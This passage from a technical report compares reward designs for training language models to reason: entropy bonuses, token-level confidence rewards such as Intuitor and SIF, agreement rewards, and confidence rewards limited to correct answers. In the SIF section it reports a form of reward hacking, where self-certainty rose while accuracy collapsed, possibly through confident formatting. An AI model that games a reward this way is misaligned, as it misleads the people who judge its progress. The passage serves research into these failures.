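Cui and colleagues also derive why entropy falls. To a first approximation, one policy-gradient step changes the entropy at a position by

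$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(w),\ \pi(w)A(w)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(w)$ is the probability of token $w$, and $A(w)$ is its advantage, or how much better than average the model does after choosing it. Rewarding a token that was already likely lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. A checker can do either, because a trace with an unusual step sometimes turns out to be right. A confidence reward does the second much less often, since unlikely tokens usually come from uncertain positions, and these lower the trace's score. So confidence rewards remove one of the ways in which entropy can recover.

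They acknowledge that lowering entropy can be safe early in training, when the model's confidence is a fairly good guide. The covariance was smaller on harder problems, which suggests that likely tokens were less reliably good.

### Does higher entropy make a model more accurate?

The link between entropy and accuracy is weaker than Cui and colleagues' formula suggests. They say themselves that it may not be universal. Jin and colleagues, who also kept entropy near its starting level while accuracy rose, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 19 ways that differed in how they limited updates or controlled entropy. The table groups those runs by the entropy they report for the trained model and averages their results on five mathematics benchmarks. (The grouping is this report's own.)

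| Entropy after training | Runs | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 6 | 44.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 4 | 44.8% | 72.9% |
| Above 0.15 | 9 | 44.2% | 73.5% |

Entropy made almost no difference to the accuracy of a single trace, but models with very low entropy solved fewer problems in 64 attempts. Before training, the model solved 68.4% of the problems at least once, and the low-entropy runs barely increased that share. The table doesn't isolate the effect of an entropy reward, because the runs differed in more than their entropy and all of them used correct answers. But it does suggest that such a reward could reduce the rarer solutions that further training or voting would need. A test with one trace per problem won't detect that loss.

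Cui and colleagues found larger benefits from preserving entropy. In their data, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens, so a very small share of tokens causes much of the fall in entropy. Their KL-Cov method penalizes large changes only at the 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens with the highest covariance. It raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. When Jin and colleagues tried KL-Cov on their 7-billion-parameter model, it kept entropy about ten times as high as GRPO did, but average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with GRPO. The benefit may depend on model size, as it did when Wang and colleagues trained only on high-entropy tokens.

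### Why not reward high entropy instead?

An entropy bonus rewards higher entropy at every token, which could help if low entropy limits exploration. Reinforcement learning for games and robots has used such bonuses for decades, but they are hard to tune in language models. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than it did without the bonus.

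Wang and colleagues object that a uniform bonus also raises entropy at the majority of tokens, where the model is already confident and variety mostly adds mistakes. Most tokens in a chain of thought complete a word or a formula in the only sensible way, whereas a robot's movements may be about equally uncertain at every step.

This objection still applies at a probability of 0.999, even though reversing the sign in the formula for the logit gap gives a pull of only 0.007 there, because the push from a correctness reward is even weaker. That push is proportional to $1-p$ when the model samples the likelier token. Dividing the entropy pull by $1-p$ gives 1.1 at a probability of 0.8 and 6.9 at 0.999, so relative to the correctness reward, the bonus is about six times as strong at 0.999 as at 0.8.

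Small changes in probability also add up at positions where the model is nearly certain. If an entropy bonus lowered the most likely token's probability from 0.999 to 0.99 at 5,000 positions, the trace would contain about 50 unlikely tokens instead of about five.

Wang and colleagues prefer to loosen the upper limit on probability increases, as they did in their own training. They observed that the tokens this affects tend to have high entropy, so the change adds variety mainly where the model is already unsure. But Cui and colleagues found that training with the looser limit became unstable later on, and Jin and colleagues point out that the change doesn't hold entropy at any particular level.

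A uniform bonus and a uniform penalty share the same weakness, which is that neither distinguishes real forks from harmless choices of wording.

### Rewarding confidence at chosen tokens

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, tested which tokens' confidence makes the best reward. They sorted the tokens in each trace by self-certainty and used the mean self-certainty of one band as the reward. With the most certain tenth, accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply. With a middle band, accuracy reached a high peak. With the least certain tenth, the model kept more of its early gain and ended at about 60% accuracy on the validation problems.

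This result fits poorly with the view that training should leave uncertain tokens alone, because the most durable reward came from making the least certain tokens more certain. This may be because a model can raise its confidence on the easiest tokens without reasoning better, for instance by writing more digits and formatting, which have high self-certainty anyway. However, the test selected tokens only for computing the reward, and the update still used every token in the trace.

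Their full method, SIF, uses the whole range of confidence levels:

1. The software discards traces that are too short (under 550 tokens in one experiment) and sorts the tokens of each remaining trace by self-certainty.
2. It averages self-certainty in ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least certain.
3. One trace beats another for the same problem if it has the higher average in at least eight windows.
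4. A trace earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. If all the traces for a problem earn the same reward, the problem has no effect on the update.

Extreme confidence in a few places can't earn a trace a high reward, as it can when the reward is a plain average. Lu and colleagues compared SIF directly with Intuitor, the GRPO method that uses mean self-certainty as its only reward. The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The SIF results are from the end of training, while the results for the other methods are from the point where validation accuracy was highest.

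| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | Majority-vote reward | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

SIF beat Intuitor's uniform reward on all three models, even though the comparison favored Intuitor. It also beat GRPO with correct answers on both Qwen models. Confidence is unlikely to indicate correctness better than the correct answers do, so GRPO could probably have done better than it did in these runs.

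The difference was greatest late in training. On Qwen3-1.7B, Intuitor's mean self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. In one example, the model kept listing and rechecking the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had already worked out that 284/2 = 142. Its mean self-certainty on that problem was higher than before accuracy declined.

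But choosing by confidence level explains little of SIF's advantage. Most of it seems to come from other parts of the method, such as requiring a clear win over most other traces and skipping problems without one. In a separate experiment on five benchmarks, SIF scored 47.2%, compared with 46.8% without the separate windows, 45.4% without the vote among traces, and 42.7% for Intuitor. Randomly discarding traces, or rewarding the two most self-certain traces in each group, didn't prevent collapse. All of these models had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

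None of this tests the most direct alternative to a uniform reward, an entropy loss applied only at real forks or only to tokens the model can safely settle. Finding the forks would be difficult because entropy alone identifies them poorly.

### Rewarding confidence in the answer

Another option is to reward certainty about the answer and leave the reasoning free to vary. The simplest way is to reward low entropy only on the answer tokens, but those tokens usually have a probability near 1 even when the answer is wrong, so the reward would differ little between right and wrong answers. None of the training experiments discussed here compares this reward with one applied equally to every token.

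Comparing the final answers of several traces avoids the problem. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* trains models to minimize semantic entropy, which is low when most traces agree on the answer. This training used no correct answers and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics benchmarks and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro.

Direct comparisons between rewards for agreement and uniform rewards have produced conflicting results. Lu and colleagues found that a majority-vote reward beat mean self-certainty on all three models, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. In Agarwal and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the reward for agreement scored 2.2 points lower than the reward for low token entropy. The two studies used different uniform rewards and different models, so neither result settles which kind of reward is better.

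### Rewarding confidence only in correct answers

The safest way to use confidence may be to reward it only when a checker has found the answer correct, so that a confidently wrong trace gets no reward. Yang and colleagues describe a similar rule in Posterior GRPO, which rewards the quality of the reasoning behind a program only if the program works, though that reward doesn't measure confidence. The rewards for falling entropy also apply only to correct answers.

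The condition doesn't remove the pressure towards uniform traces. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when every trace is right. Suppose four correct traces earn 1 point each, and two of them get a bonus of 0.01 for low entropy. After scaling, those two get +1 and the other two get −1, as if two traces had been right and two wrong. On problems the model always solves, training would then push it away from correct but less confident solutions. Adding the bonus after scaling, or leaving out the division, would keep the bonus's effect small.

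Experiments haven't isolated how much it helps to give the entropy bonus only to correct traces. When Xiong and colleagues removed the correctness reward from their training for falling entropy, they removed both the checker's signal and the condition on the bonus. A clean test would keep the correctness reward in two runs and give the same entropy bonus to every trace in one run and only to correct traces in the other.
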